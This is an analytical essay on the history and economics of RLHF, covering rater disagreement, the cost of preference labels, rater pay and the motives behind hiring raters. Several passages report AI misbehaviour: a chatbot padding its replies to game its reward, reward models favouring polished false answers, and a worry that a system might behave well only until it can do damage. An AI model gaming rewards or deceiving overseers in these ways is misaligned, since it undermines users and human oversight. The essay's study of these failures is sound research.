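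Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not raters' errors. Their examples support this, but their percentages are less reliable. The samples were small, and when three of the authors classified the same pairs, their chance-corrected agreement was a little under 0.6. Disagreement about answers of different lengths also doesn't prove that raters' tastes differ, since a rater may choose the shorter answer only to avoid reading the longer one.

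Reward models still clearly favor one answer in these divided pairs. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 between the two answers' scores when people agreed on the better one, 1.22 when they were divided, and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers. A policy trained on such scores learns to give everyone the long answer, or everyone the short one, almost as strongly as it learns to avoid nonsense. Zhang and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores instead of a single number, and it was better at identifying the pairs that divide people. Researchers could not have studied much of this with the public HelpSteer2 data, because its creators had removed the examples with high disagreement.

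Ghafouri and colleagues add that some disagreements look like differences in values when two people want the same things from a chatbot but understand "helpful" differently. Asking separately whether an answer is accurate, complete and clearly written reduces this problem. They also warn that people rate greetings and other trivial exchanges because the task requires it, and that forcing an unsure person to choose hides the uncertainty. The 2019 raters always had to pick one text, which may partly explain their disagreement.

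### Experts disagree too

Ignorance may not be the main cause, because there is some evidence that experts with plenty of time don't agree much more often. In *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of realistic work tasks, people who worked in the relevant occupation compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. They spent over an hour on each comparison on average and agreed 71% of the time, about as often as freelancers comparing short Reddit summaries. The work they compared was far more complicated than the summaries, though, so people without their expertise might have agreed less often.

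The three mental health specialists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* agreed less. They scored chatbot answers on several qualities, and only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the answers. The rest came from disagreement and measurement error. The specialists disagreed most about the answers with the highest stakes. On whether an answer respected professional boundaries and included ethical disclaimers, alpha was −0.20, which is worse than chance. When one specialist gave a high score, the others tended to give a low one.

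Random mistakes rarely produce such a pattern. The researchers attribute it to different clinical frameworks, with each expert consistently applying a different idea of good care. Averaging the scores doesn't solve this. Real differences between answers accounted for about 9% of the variation in a single expert's scores for boundaries and disclaimers, and only 22% of the variation in the average of all three. A developer who trains on the average gets a compromise that perhaps none of the experts would endorse.

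People agree far more often on narrow questions. For *MKA* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on professional tasks, specialists marked individual criteria as passed or failed for 50 pieces of work and agreed 99.8% of the time. Because about 70% of the weighted criteria passed, they would have agreed 57.6% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, their agreement is still 0.996. An automated grader agreed with the specialists 96.2% of the time.

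The people who graded *GDPval* had to decide which whole piece of work was better, which meant deciding how much each strength and weakness mattered. With pass-or-fail criteria, somebody has already made those decisions by choosing the criteria and their weights. If two specialists would have written different lists, the agreement rate doesn't record that disagreement. The difference in agreement therefore doesn't show that the *GDPval* graders were less competent.

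### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

All these measures compare raters with each other, so none can detect a mistake that every rater makes. The majority-vote calculation assumed that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in 20% of comparisons the better-written answer contains a false statement that nobody checks, so every rater chooses it. On the other 80%, raters are right 83% of the time, as before. Agreement rises from 72% to about 78%, because all raters choose the same false answers, but the share of correct labels falls from 83% to about 67%. A majority vote of three raters raises that share only to 74%, and adding more raters can't raise it above 80%.

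The 2019 preference for copied sentences may have been a shared shortcut of this kind. On summaries, the raters agreed with each other more often (46%) than with the authors (38%), while on happy text they agreed more often with the authors. This would fit if the raters shared a standard for summaries that the authors did not. But the 8-point gap is only about one and a half times its margin of error. The authors also compared labels only on summaries from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied whole sentences, so the test could hardly have shown how much raters liked copying.

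The higher agreement among InstructGPT's unscreened held-out raters is ambiguous for the same reason. They may have been excellent judges, or they may have relied on something easy to see, such as length, which would make them agree more often than raters who weighed accuracy against tone.

To detect a mistake that raters share, developers need a standard that doesn't come from those raters. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on comparisons that researchers had written to represent helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The model scored the intended answer higher 86% of the time, while people in a separate test by another laboratory averaged 75%. But in all three cases where the model was confidently wrong, it scored a polished, misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One answer admits ignorance,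 while the other claims to be based on a search of a government website and gives the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model scored the false answer too highly because a person had written it, while the training data contained only text from models. Their crowdworkers had also not been expected to check facts, so more labels from the same people might not have corrected the error.

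## What does a preference label cost?

In 2017, researchers estimated that their labels for Atari games cost less than a cent each. Vendors now quote from about 50 cents to several dollars for a comparison of two texts, and more if the rater has to be an expert. Much of the difference comes from the time a person needs to judge the samples. These prices leave out much of what a developer spends, such as the cost of unusable labels and the researchers' time.

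### An Atari label at the minimum wage

Christiano and colleagues estimated in a footnote that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work. At the US minimum wage, then $7.25 an hour, that comes to about $36, or 0.7 cents per label. Training an agent took about a day on a rented machine that cost about $700 a month, so they put the computing cost at about $25.

The $36 figure is calculated from the minimum wage and 3.6 seconds per label. The contractors may have earned more, and they took three to five seconds per label on average. At five seconds, the same labels would take almost seven hours and cost about $50. Neither figure includes the time contractors spent waiting for clips or learning a game, or any of the researchers' time.

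Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost about as much as the feedback. Labels cost $36 and computing cost $25. Halving the number of labels would save $18, or 30% of the total, and halving it again would save another $9. Learning a reward model had already cut the amount of human interaction by a factor of roughly 1,000. Without that reduction, the feedback for one game would have cost about $36,000 at the same wage.

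The argument depends on labels and computing having similar prices. If the computing had cost $5, labels would have made up 88% of the bill, and using fewer of them would have been well worth the effort. The argument also covers only money, not the inconvenience of needing a contractor to be available for a whole day of training.

### What an hour of labeling buys

A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* assumed a slightly slower pace of 750 labels an hour. At that pace, its largest set of 6,800 labels would take about nine hours and cost $66 at the same minimum wage, or just under a cent per label.

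Ibarz and colleagues give a figure of "a few hundred bits per hour" of a person's time without deriving it, but simple arithmetic could explain it. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so 750 choices carry at most 750 bits. With 5% to 10% of the labels wrong, the range they observed, the maximum falls to between 400 and 535 bits. Many pairs are also uninformative, especially in games where points are rare and neither clip contains any. And a preference doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other.

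Demonstrations took little time by comparison, with recordings lasting from about 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert. The professional game tester who made them was presumably paid more than the minimum wage, but the project did not pay for the tester's years of practice.

The researchers also got 1,000 free labels by pairing each clip in the first 500 comparisons with a random clip from the demonstrations and automatically marking the demonstration as better. At the wage used here, paying a person for these labels would have cost about $10. The automatic labels improved results in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge but worsened them in Breakout, where the tester had played badly. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 preference labels, the agent did better in its worst game than it did in the median game with 6,800 preference labels and no demonstrations.

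### Why text costs more

A rater can watch two clips in a few seconds. To judge two summaries of a Reddit post, the rater has to read the post, which in the 2020 project could be 512 tokens long, or roughly 380 words. Reading that takes about a minute and a half. The raters also wrote down what they thought each summary meant before they saw the post.

Stiennon and colleagues report that their training data took "thousands of labeler hours". They paid by the hour but don't give the rate, so any price per label is guesswork. If, for illustration, the work took between 2,000 and 5,000 hours, it would average about 2 to 5 minutes for each of the 64,832 published comparisons. At the 2017 minimum wage, a label would cost 22 to 56 cents, or 31 to 77 times as much as an Atari label.

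The table compares labels at this one wage to show how much the work has grown. It does not record what people earned.

| Labels | Time per label | Cost at $7.25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2017 | 3.6 seconds | 0.7 cents |
| Atari, 2018 | 4.8 seconds | 1.0 cent |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 (illustration) | 2 to 5 minutes | 22 to 56 cents |
| Professional work in *GDPval*, 2025 | over an hour on average | over $7.25 |

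The figure in the last row is far too low, because no company could hire experienced professionals at the minimum wage. Even at that wage, one such comparison costs 1,000 times as much as an Atari label.

Each additional label also improved the reward model less. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the model's accuracy by only about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. In the illustration, going from 32,000 comparisons to 65,000 cost between $7,000 and $18,000. The next doubling would cost twice that for a similar gain, so at some point a developer would gain more by spending the money on a larger reward model.

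The labels probably cost at least as much as the final training run. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days (days of work by a single graphics processor). At the 2017 price of $25 per GPU-day, this would cost $8,000, though the hardware was probably different. The wages in the illustration come to between $14,500 and $36,250.

The expense also kept the researchers from testing whether the raters' time would have been better spent writing good summaries for the model to imitate. That test would have required buying about as many hours of writing as they had bought of comparing, which they decided was prohibitively expensive. The 2020 results therefore show that preference labels improved the summaries, but not whether the labels were the best use of the money.

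### Costs that a price per label leaves out

A price per label usually covers one answer to one question. The developer needs usable labels, and these cost more. A simple formula for the full cost is

$$c = \frac{(1+v)\,w\,m}{60\,u} + \frac{F}{N}$$

Here $w$ is the hourly wage, $m$ is the number of minutes per answer, $v$ is the vendor's margin as a share of wages, and $u$ is the share of answers that become new, usable training labels. $F$ stands for fixed costs such as recruiting, screening, software and researchers' time, and $N$ is the number of usable labels.

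Suppose a rater earns $7.25 an hour and takes three minutes per answer, which comes to 36 cents. If the vendor adds 30% and 70% of the answers are usable, each usable answer costs 67 cents. Fixed costs of $50,000 spread over 65,000 labels add 77 cents per label, for a total of $1.44. The margin and fixed costs are invented, but they illustrate how the full cost can reach four times the wage. With ten times as many labels and the same fixed costs, the total would fall to 75 cents, which gives large buyers an advantage.

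Ziegler and colleagues gave 5% of their questions to five people each to measure agreement. If the other questions got one answer each, every 100 questions took 120 answers. The paper's label counts include the repeats, so its 60,000 labels covered only about 50,000 different questions.

Ziegler and colleagues used more labels to evaluate their summarization models than to train any one of them. To compare the models with each other and with human summaries, they ran 11 matchups on each of two datasets. Each matchup covered 1,024 texts, with three raters per text. That makes about 67,600 judgments in total.

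For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank answers to about 51,000 prompts but trained the reward model on only 33,000 of them. They used the other 35% to test the model's predictions on customers whose data was not in the training set. They also encouraged raters to mark answers of similar quality as ties, then dropped the ties from training. These decisions were sensible, but the raters' time cost the same whether or not their labels were used for training.

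Test questions for catching careless raters also add to the cost, as do labels from raters who are later dismissed. The largest cost may be the researchers' time. Stiennon and colleagues mention "significant researcher time" for quality control but give no figure. An hour-long video call about a disputed summary costs an hour of the rater's wage plus an hour of the researcher's much higher salary.

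### Ranking several answers at once

Ziegler and colleagues had raters choose among four texts, and Ouyang and colleagues had them rank up to nine, so that a rater could judge several answers after reading the prompt once.

Suppose a rater needs 60 seconds to read a prompt and 20 seconds for each answer. The table shows what different tasks would then yield, ignoring the extra time needed to rank many answers.

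| Task | Total time | Pairs | Time per pair | Maximum information | Time per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | 100 s | 1 | 100 s | 1 bit | 100 s |
| Pick the best of four | 140 s | 3 | 47 s | 2 bits | 70 s |
| Rank four | 140 s | 6 | 23 s | 4.6 bits | 31 s |
| Rank nine | 240 s | 36 | 7 s | 18.5 bits | 13 s |

Ranking nine answers costs one-fifteenth as much per pair as choosing between two, but only about one-eighth as much per unit of information, because many of the pairs are redundant. If a rater puts answer A above B and B above C, it follows that A is above C, so the third pair adds nothing.

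A single mistake can also affect many pairs in a ranking. A rater who misunderstands the prompt may get most of the 36 pairs wrong, and a rater who dislikes long answers will mark down the same long answer in eight of them. The errors would vary much more if the 36 pairs came from different prompts and different people. The InstructGPT researchers therefore kept all the pairs from each ranking together in training. This also saved computation, because the reward model scored each of the nine answers once instead of once for every pair it appeared in.

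Ranking nine answers is hard work, and raters probably need more than the assumed 20 seconds per answer. InstructGPT's raters scored each answer from 1 to 7 and answered further questions about it, such as whether it contained made-up information or harmful advice, before ranking the whole set.

All this makes a "price per comparison" hard to interpret. InstructGPT's 33,000 training rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers each ranking covered. A $3.60 ranking of 36 pairs could count as one label at $3.60 or as 36 labels at 10 cents each.

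### Labeling compared with training GPT-3

All these sums are small next to the cost of building a large language model. Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days, each a day's work for a computer that performs a million billion operations per second. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, imitating the raters' answers took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which together is 1.8% of GPT-3's total. That figure leaves out the reward model and the experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues say the whole project, including experiments and data collection, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

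"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" doesn't give the cost of the labels separately. If each of the 51,000 rankings took ten minutes, which is only a guess, the total would be 8,500 hours. Forty people working full-time could finish this in a little over five weeks. They would need more time to write the 13,000 or so example answers and to judge the finished models.

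Ouyang and colleagues conclude from this that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for their customers' requests. Raters preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, which supports this conclusion. But the two kinds of spending aren't really alternatives, because InstructGPT starts from a pretrained GPT-3 model, and without that pretraining its outputs would not have been worth ranking. The comparison is better evidence that labels were cheap for a company that had already paid for a large model.

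It is therefore a little surprising that most of the InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater "for cost reasons". Adding a second rater for every ranking would have doubled the labeling bill, but the bill would still have been small compared with GPT-3's. The researchers presumably had their own budget, and money is usually better spent on labeling a new prompt than on labeling an old one again. But with single labels, they could not see where their raters disagreed.

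### What buyers pay now

Recent prices are hard to find, and most come from companies that sell the labels. Digital Divide Data, an annotation vendor, says a general comparison may cost "well under a dollar to several dollars". Comparisons that need legal, medical or financial expertise can cost substantially more. Second Talent, another vendor, gives a range of $0.50 to $5.00 per preference sample.

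Both vendors published these figures without a date or supporting data, so they are only a rough guide. Second Talent also prices an example answer for a model to imitate at $0.10 to $1.00, much less than a preference label. This is odd, because writing a good answer normally takes longer than choosing between two. The price may be for examples that somebody only checks or edits.

The ranges at least fit the illustration for summaries. Three minutes of work at $7.25 an hour costs 36 cents, and a higher wage, a vendor's margin and quality control could easily raise this above a dollar. At Second Talent's prices, the 1.4 million comparisons Meta bought for *Llama 2* would cost between $700,000 and $7 million. Meta may have paid quite different prices in 2023, and a buyer of that size can negotiate.

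According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collecting good preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and a contract of about $500,000 is a small one. The vendor delivers the labels in weekly batches, typically over six weeks. At $0.50 to $5.00 per comparison, $500,000 would buy between 100,000 and a million comparisons.

The first weeks are spent largely on working out what the buyer wants, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. If the first two of six equal batches are useless, each usable label costs 50% more. Lambert hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. An inexperienced team may not manage this, and then has to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. He thinks developers have probably "wasted" millions of dollars on datasets that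 were never used in a final model, and considers this a normal cost of the business.

Vendors have a limited supply of good raters and tend to favor large or famous customers, so a newcomer may have to wait. Buyers must book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead, and can't simply postpone it if they would prefer to wait for a better model. Vendors often discount the first batches to win customers. Lambert also reports that some vendors have failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action, and that the standard terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the results publicly.

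This helps explain why many new projects do without fresh human labels. According to Lambert, they use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

### How much cheaper are labels from an AI?

A language model that compares two answers charges by the token. Its price per label is

$$c_{\text{AI}} = n_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens it reads and writes, and the two $p$'s are the prices per token. Suppose the judge reads 1,000 tokens, enough for a Reddit post, two summaries and some instructions, and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it chooses. At assumed prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the label costs 1.2 cents. The summary labels in the earlier illustration cost 19 to 47 times as much.

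Actual prices vary widely between models. Most of the 1.2 cents pays for the reasoning, so a judge that answers with a single word would cost about 0.2 cents. Repeating the question with the answers swapped, to check whether their order affects the choice, doubles the price.

Checking an AI judge's labels can cost more than producing them. If a person reviews 5% of the labels at 40 cents each, this adds 2 cents to the average cost of a label and brings it to 3.2 cents. Human review then accounts for more than 60% of the cost. Compared with paying a person 40 cents for every label, this saves about 37 cents a label, and a free AI model would raise the saving only to 38 cents.

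The cost gap between human and AI labels is even wider for professional work, because an expert's time is so expensive. This is also the work where an expert's check matters most. Lambert says the mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is not public, so outsiders don't know how the leading companies balance cost against the need for expert checks.

### How were the raters treated?

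The price a customer pays for a label covers the vendor's costs and profit as well as the rater's pay. If a vendor charges $1 for a comparison that takes three minutes, the customer pays $20 per hour of rating, and the rater earns less than that.

How raters are paid also affects their incentive to read carefully. Stiennon and colleagues paid the same hourly wage however many comparisons a person completed. If raters were instead paid 50 cents per comparison, one who took two minutes on each would earn $15 an hour and one who took five minutes would earn $6. Careful reading would lower a rater's hourly pay, and shortcuts such as looking for copied sentences would raise it.

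The most direct evidence of raters' own views is a voluntary, anonymous survey answered by 19 InstructGPT raters. Seventeen agreed that their pay was fair, and two were neutral. All 19 were glad to have done the work, and 18 found it enjoyable and engaging. Six said it was repetitive, and seven said it was not. The raters also appreciated how much the researchers communicated with them.

These are good results, but the raters were answering questions from the people who had hired them, and perhaps half the team didn't reply. "Fair" is also relative to other available work, and the same hourly rate would mean very different things to American, Filipino and Bangladeshi respondents. The project was also unusually attentive to its raters, so the survey is weak evidence about people who work through a vendor for an unnamed client.

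An hourly rate doesn't reflect the problem of irregular work. Katya, the writer at Mercor, lost her first project after two days. Someone in that position may earn a good wage for the hours they work and still not know what they will earn next month.

Content moderators, who decide whether posts should stay on an online platform, do a different job from preference raters, so reports about their pay and distress are not evidence about preference raters in general. But the two jobs sometimes overlap. To measure toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues had people rate three models' continuations of 1,729 sentence openings, with and without an instruction to be respectful. This produced more than 10,000 texts, and the researchers had deliberately included many openings that were already toxic. A rater who spends a week on such material has a harder job than one who compares summaries of dating advice,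 even if both earn the same.

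## Did safety goals or engineering convenience drive the move to hired raters?

Safety concerns largely explain why researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked on learning from human judgment when they did, but much less about why they used hired raters. Their main stated reason for hiring raters was that they had little time to do the judging themselves, and teams with other aims also paid strangers to judge machine output.

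The research did not strictly require hired raters. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used its authors' own labels to teach a robot to do a backflip, and a synthetic oracle to answer most of the other questions. A company with no interest in safety could also hire raters to make a better product.

### What the researchers said about safety

Christiano and colleagues begin their 2017 paper with a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. If its designer cannot write down the exact goal and uses a rough substitute, the robot may maximize the substitute without doing what the designer wanted. They connect this problem to concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems". The works they cite here include *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that two of them, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, co-wrote. One problem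 it describes is how to train a system when checking its behavior properly is too expensive to do often. The 2017 abstract presents the new method as a solution to much the same problem, because it reduces the cost of human oversight.

The companies put more weight on safety in their announcements. OpenAI called removing the need for hand-written goals "one step towards building safe AI systems". Leike and colleagues at DeepMind warned that getting a goal even slightly wrong could lead to dangerous behavior.

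In 2019, OpenAI said its first language project aimed to "move safety techniques closer" to the general task of machines talking to humans. Ziegler and colleagues explain that language mattered because several proposals for supervising very capable systems depend on conversation between people and machines. These proposals cannot work with an agent that only plays Pong. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges who is right. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones for AI assistants to answer. In recursive reward modeling, systems trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next system.

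A year later, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that a false summary is easy to notice and does little harm, but that more capable systems will make subtler and more serious mistakes. They were particularly interested in tasks where people cannot easily judge the output.

Christiano gave the fullest account of the motives later, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He says he already believed in 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align AI, meaning to make it do what people want, was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He published his first post on the subject that year. He also expected the method to have problems, because the consequences of an action are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it had a chance to do serious damage.

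According to Christiano, most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human evaluations was impractical for more ordinary reasons. They therefore had no interest in the deeper difficulties. He wanted a working version so that people would start on those difficulties, and hoped to have a prototype of amplification by the end of 2018. (He estimates that his schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.)

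### How much do stated motives prove?

Published reasons are weak evidence of what caused a decision. Authors choose reasons that suit their readers, and a paper with six or ten authors may have several motives behind it. People can also sincerely hold a motive that did not affect what they did.

These papers don't give a single motive either. Before they mention misalignment, Christiano and colleagues say that handling poorly defined goals would greatly expand the impact of deep reinforcement learning. They then list four requirements for a solution, all of which a company selling household robots would want: it should work for tasks where people can recognize the desired behavior but not demonstrate it, let non-experts teach the agent, scale to large problems, and use little of people's time.

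Ziegler and colleagues call their work important "both from a capability and safety perspective". The capability argument is that imitation doesn't correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes on its own, and that formulas such as ROUGE are poor goals. Stiennon and colleagues say in their introduction that long-term concerns motivated the work "in part", but in their section on broader impacts they say that aligning algorithms with the designer's preferences was the primary motivation. NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, required authors to discuss broader impacts that year, which may have encouraged the stronger wording.

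Christiano's recollections have a different weakness. He was defending himself against people who thought the research had done harm, so he had a reason to stress its safety purpose. But he admits to missed schedules and wrong predictions, and he names colleagues who could have contradicted him. The 2017 and 2019 papers also support his account because they mention the same safety concerns, which he could not have added in hindsight.

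We can learn more by asking whether teams with other motives made the same choices. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{safety} \mid \text{choice})}{P(\text{no safety} \mid \text{choice})} = \frac{P(\text{safety})}{P(\text{no safety})} \times \frac{P(\text{choice} \mid \text{safety})}{P(\text{choice} \mid \text{no safety})}$$

We can't infer much about a team's motives from a choice that almost every team would make. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 90% of teams with a safety motive would hire raters, and 80% of teams without one would too. If we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a team has a safety motive, learning that it hired raters raises that chance to only 53%.

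### Two projects with different aims

Florian Böhm and others at universities in Germany and Israel trained summarization systems on a learned reward in 2019, around the same time as OpenAI. Their paper, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, gives a purely practical reason: ROUGE makes a poor reward. The researchers counted a summary as good if people rated it at least 0.5 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1, and ranked it among the best two of five. Only about 40% of the summaries that ROUGE rated good met this standard.

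The team reused ratings that another group had collected from crowdworkers instead of hiring its own raters. The ratings covered 500 news articles with five summaries each, and five workers rated the overall quality of each summary, giving 12,500 ratings. People rated summaries from systems trained on the learned reward higher than those from systems trained on ROUGE. Training a reward model on strangers' judgments was therefore a natural next step for people who only wanted better summaries.

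The other project involved chatbots. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) rejected the approach of Christiano and colleagues because having people press a button to show their preferences "does not scale". They put more than 40 chatbots online, collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies, and calculated rewards from signs of enjoyment, including cheerful language, long conversations, and the number of times a user typed "ha".

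Users could also vote individual replies up or down, but they rarely did, even though the instructions told them to. A bot trained on the votes scored a total of 13.0 points when people rated it on five seven-point scales, compared with 15.4 for a bot trained on the cheerfulness of users' messages. The margins of error are about 1.5 points each, so this is only modest evidence that the votes were worse. Still, a developer who needs thousands of explicit judgments would understandably pay raters for them, since people who come to chat have little reason to keep grading replies.

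Jaques and colleagues did have some safety concerns. They wanted to test a chatbot before releasing it to the public, to ensure that its behavior was "safe and appropriate for humans". But they worried about a bot that insults its users, which had little to do with whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Both papers are also from 2019, two years after the Atari work, and Jaques and colleagues cite that work. The papers therefore cannot show whether somebody without a safety motive would have invented the method in 2017. They are better evidence of which parts of it other people found useful.

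### Which choices needed a safety motive?

A team does not need a safety goal to adopt a learned reward model. The model is useful whenever an agent needs more practice than people can watch, and Böhm and colleagues had a different practical reason for using one. Safety concerns make errors in the reward model more worrying, but commercial developers have reason to worry about them too. One of the chatbots by Jaques and colleagues learned to ask a question in every reply and to fill each reply to the maximum length, because this earned a high reward. It produced text like "where did you say to me?", which customers would not want.

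OpenAI's language projects adopted this remedy, a penalty that keeps a model's writing close to the original model's. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both credit it to Jaques and colleagues, who used it to make a chatbot sound natural. At OpenAI, it was one of the main protections against reward hacking.

Asking people for comparisons was an engineering choice, made for reasons unrelated to long-term risk. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly for consistency, and Stiennon and colleagues support the choice with research on evaluating dialogue systems.

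Böhm and colleagues turned scores for summaries into comparisons. Each of their 500 articles had five summaries, which make ten pairs, for a total of 5,000 pairs minus any ties. They trained some reward models to predict the scores, and used the same formula as Christiano and colleagues to train others to predict which summary in a pair had the higher score. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* reports that training on pairs generally worked better, because a reward model mainly has to put summaries in the right order. It adds that preferences are cheaper to collect than ratings.

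The motives for using non-expert raters are more mixed. The 2017 team wanted a method that ordinary users could apply, and Leike and colleagues stressed that people with no technical experience could teach an agent a complex goal. Hiring contractors who did not know the algorithm was a reasonable way to test this. Letting more people say what an AI system should do matters for safety, but it also makes the technology easier to sell.

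Christiano also says that in 2017 he considered relying entirely on synthetic feedback, which would have been enough to show that an agent can learn from a practical number of answers. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. This is the most direct evidence of why the experiments used human raters. Convincing skeptics was part of Christiano's safety strategy, but researchers with any other goal would also have wanted a convincing experiment.

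By 2020 the reason for hiring raters was simpler. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries that were good by their own standards, but they had "limited capacity to do comparisons", so they hired people to do them. A team with no safety aim would have done the same, because researchers can't label 65,000 pairs of summaries while also building the models.

They also give an ethical argument for hiring outsiders. Where people disagree about how a model should behave, they say, researchers' own labels are probably the wrong standard, and the workforce should include people from the groups the technology affects. This argument is unrelated to saving time, but it concerns future projects, since for summaries they wanted raters who agreed with them.

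Neither OpenAI language paper explains why the researchers used outside vendors, but the arrangement Ziegler and colleagues describe suggests convenience. Their program sent Scale a text with four possible continuations or summaries, and Scale's software returned the number of the best one. The researchers could use a human judgment much like the output of any other function, without recruiting or scheduling anybody. Convenience was probably not the only consideration, though, because Stiennon and colleagues took over the training and checking of raters a year later.

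Stiennon and colleagues usually paid for only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, which makes sense whatever the model is for. Böhm and colleagues had five ratings per summary because they used data another group had collected to evaluate summaries, where repeated judgments are more useful. The difference therefore doesn't show that academics were more careful than a safety team.

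### Why give up continuous feedback?

The choice to collect feedback in batches is the hardest to explain by safety alone. Ziegler and colleagues decided to give up continuous feedback partly because the software was hard to build and debug, even though some of them had helped show that such feedback limited reward hacking in Atari.

Human oversight can fail because raters don't see what the policy is currently doing, or because they see it and reward the wrong thing. Live labeling helps with the first problem. The second was worse in the 2019 summarization experiments, because raters saw summaries copied from the source text throughout training and kept choosing them. Collecting labels from the same raters more quickly would have reinforced the copying sooner.

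Ziegler and colleagues seem to have seen it this way, since they name data quality as the limiting factor in their conclusion. Stiennon and colleagues likewise present collecting data in batches and keeping closer contact with raters as ways to improve the data. The closer contact was not convenient, but raters came to agree with the researchers more often.

Learning from a fixed dataset can also have a safety advantage. Jaques and colleagues argue that a chatbot that learns while it talks to the public can pick up bad behavior before anyone has tested it. They cite a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious within 24 hours for its offensive messages. A developer who trains on stored data can examine the new model before deciding whether to release it.

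This reply is persuasive about why the 2020 team worked as it did, but it doesn't show that safety was the deciding motive. A company that only wanted to sell good summaries would also have objected to copied ones and wanted reliable labels. The researchers never measured how much protection they lost by working in batches. To do so, they would have had to run a live system and a batched one with the same raters, instructions and starting model, then look for behavior that the reward model overrated.

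### From research to a product

According to Christiano, his team improved the summarization method until it seemed ready for production, and some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this work, which moved to a separate team and produced InstructGPT. The product motive is easier to see in InstructGPT than in the earlier projects, because most of the later prompts came from customers and OpenAI made the models the default in its paid service in January 2022.

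The instruction to put helpfulness first when labeling training data is also consistent with the goal of building a product. A team whose overriding aim was to prevent harm might first have decided when the model should refuse a user's request.

For most requests, the two motives lead to the same label. A customer who asks for a summary of a contract doesn't want invented clauses, and neither does a researcher who worries about dishonest AI. The motives conflict when a user wants something harmful, or when a false answer is so convincing that the customer is satisfied with it. A commercial developer may never hear about the second kind of mistake, because nobody complains. Christiano, Stiennon and their colleagues said they ultimately wanted to work on this second problem, and hiring more raters of the same kind does not solve it.

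### Was RLHF safety work at all?

Some people who worry about AI risk think that RLHF mainly made AI more useful and profitable, and so made dangerous systems arrive sooner. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was responsible for most of the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. He or she estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

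Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, was trained for conversation, and showed the public how far language models had already come. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He had also seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, was only modestly better than its predecessor, text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained the older model to imitate outputs that human reviewers rated highly, and the newer one with reinforcement learning on a reward model.

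This comparison is not decisive, because the two models may have differed in other ways and average performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how a chatbot behaves when users try to provoke it. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation but noticed a clear improvement with ChatGPT on its release day.

Both models depended on human ratings, and that matters more to the question of hired raters than the dispute over how to use the ratings once OpenAI had bought them. Even if Christiano is right that reinforcement learning added little, OpenAI still needed people to say which outputs were good.

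The two sides disagreed less about the amount of harm than their language suggests. The commenter put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano thought his own research from 2017 to 2020 had brought it forward by perhaps a few days. Neither side had a way to test these guesses.

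Christiano's defense relies partly on the claim that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. A critic objected that the safety team achieved nothing if others would have developed it, and sped up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", since this is the main effect of most research. An earlier start gave safety researchers more time to study the method's failures. If nobody else would have developed RLHF, he said, the harm from speeding up AI would still have to be weighed against the benefits.

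That is a reasonable answer to the critic, but it weakens any claim that safety research is the reason hired raters exist. If commercial developers would have adopted RLHF anyway, they would have needed a large supply of judgments, and vendors were already selling them. By Christiano's account, safety goals affected when this happened and who did it first more than whether it happened.

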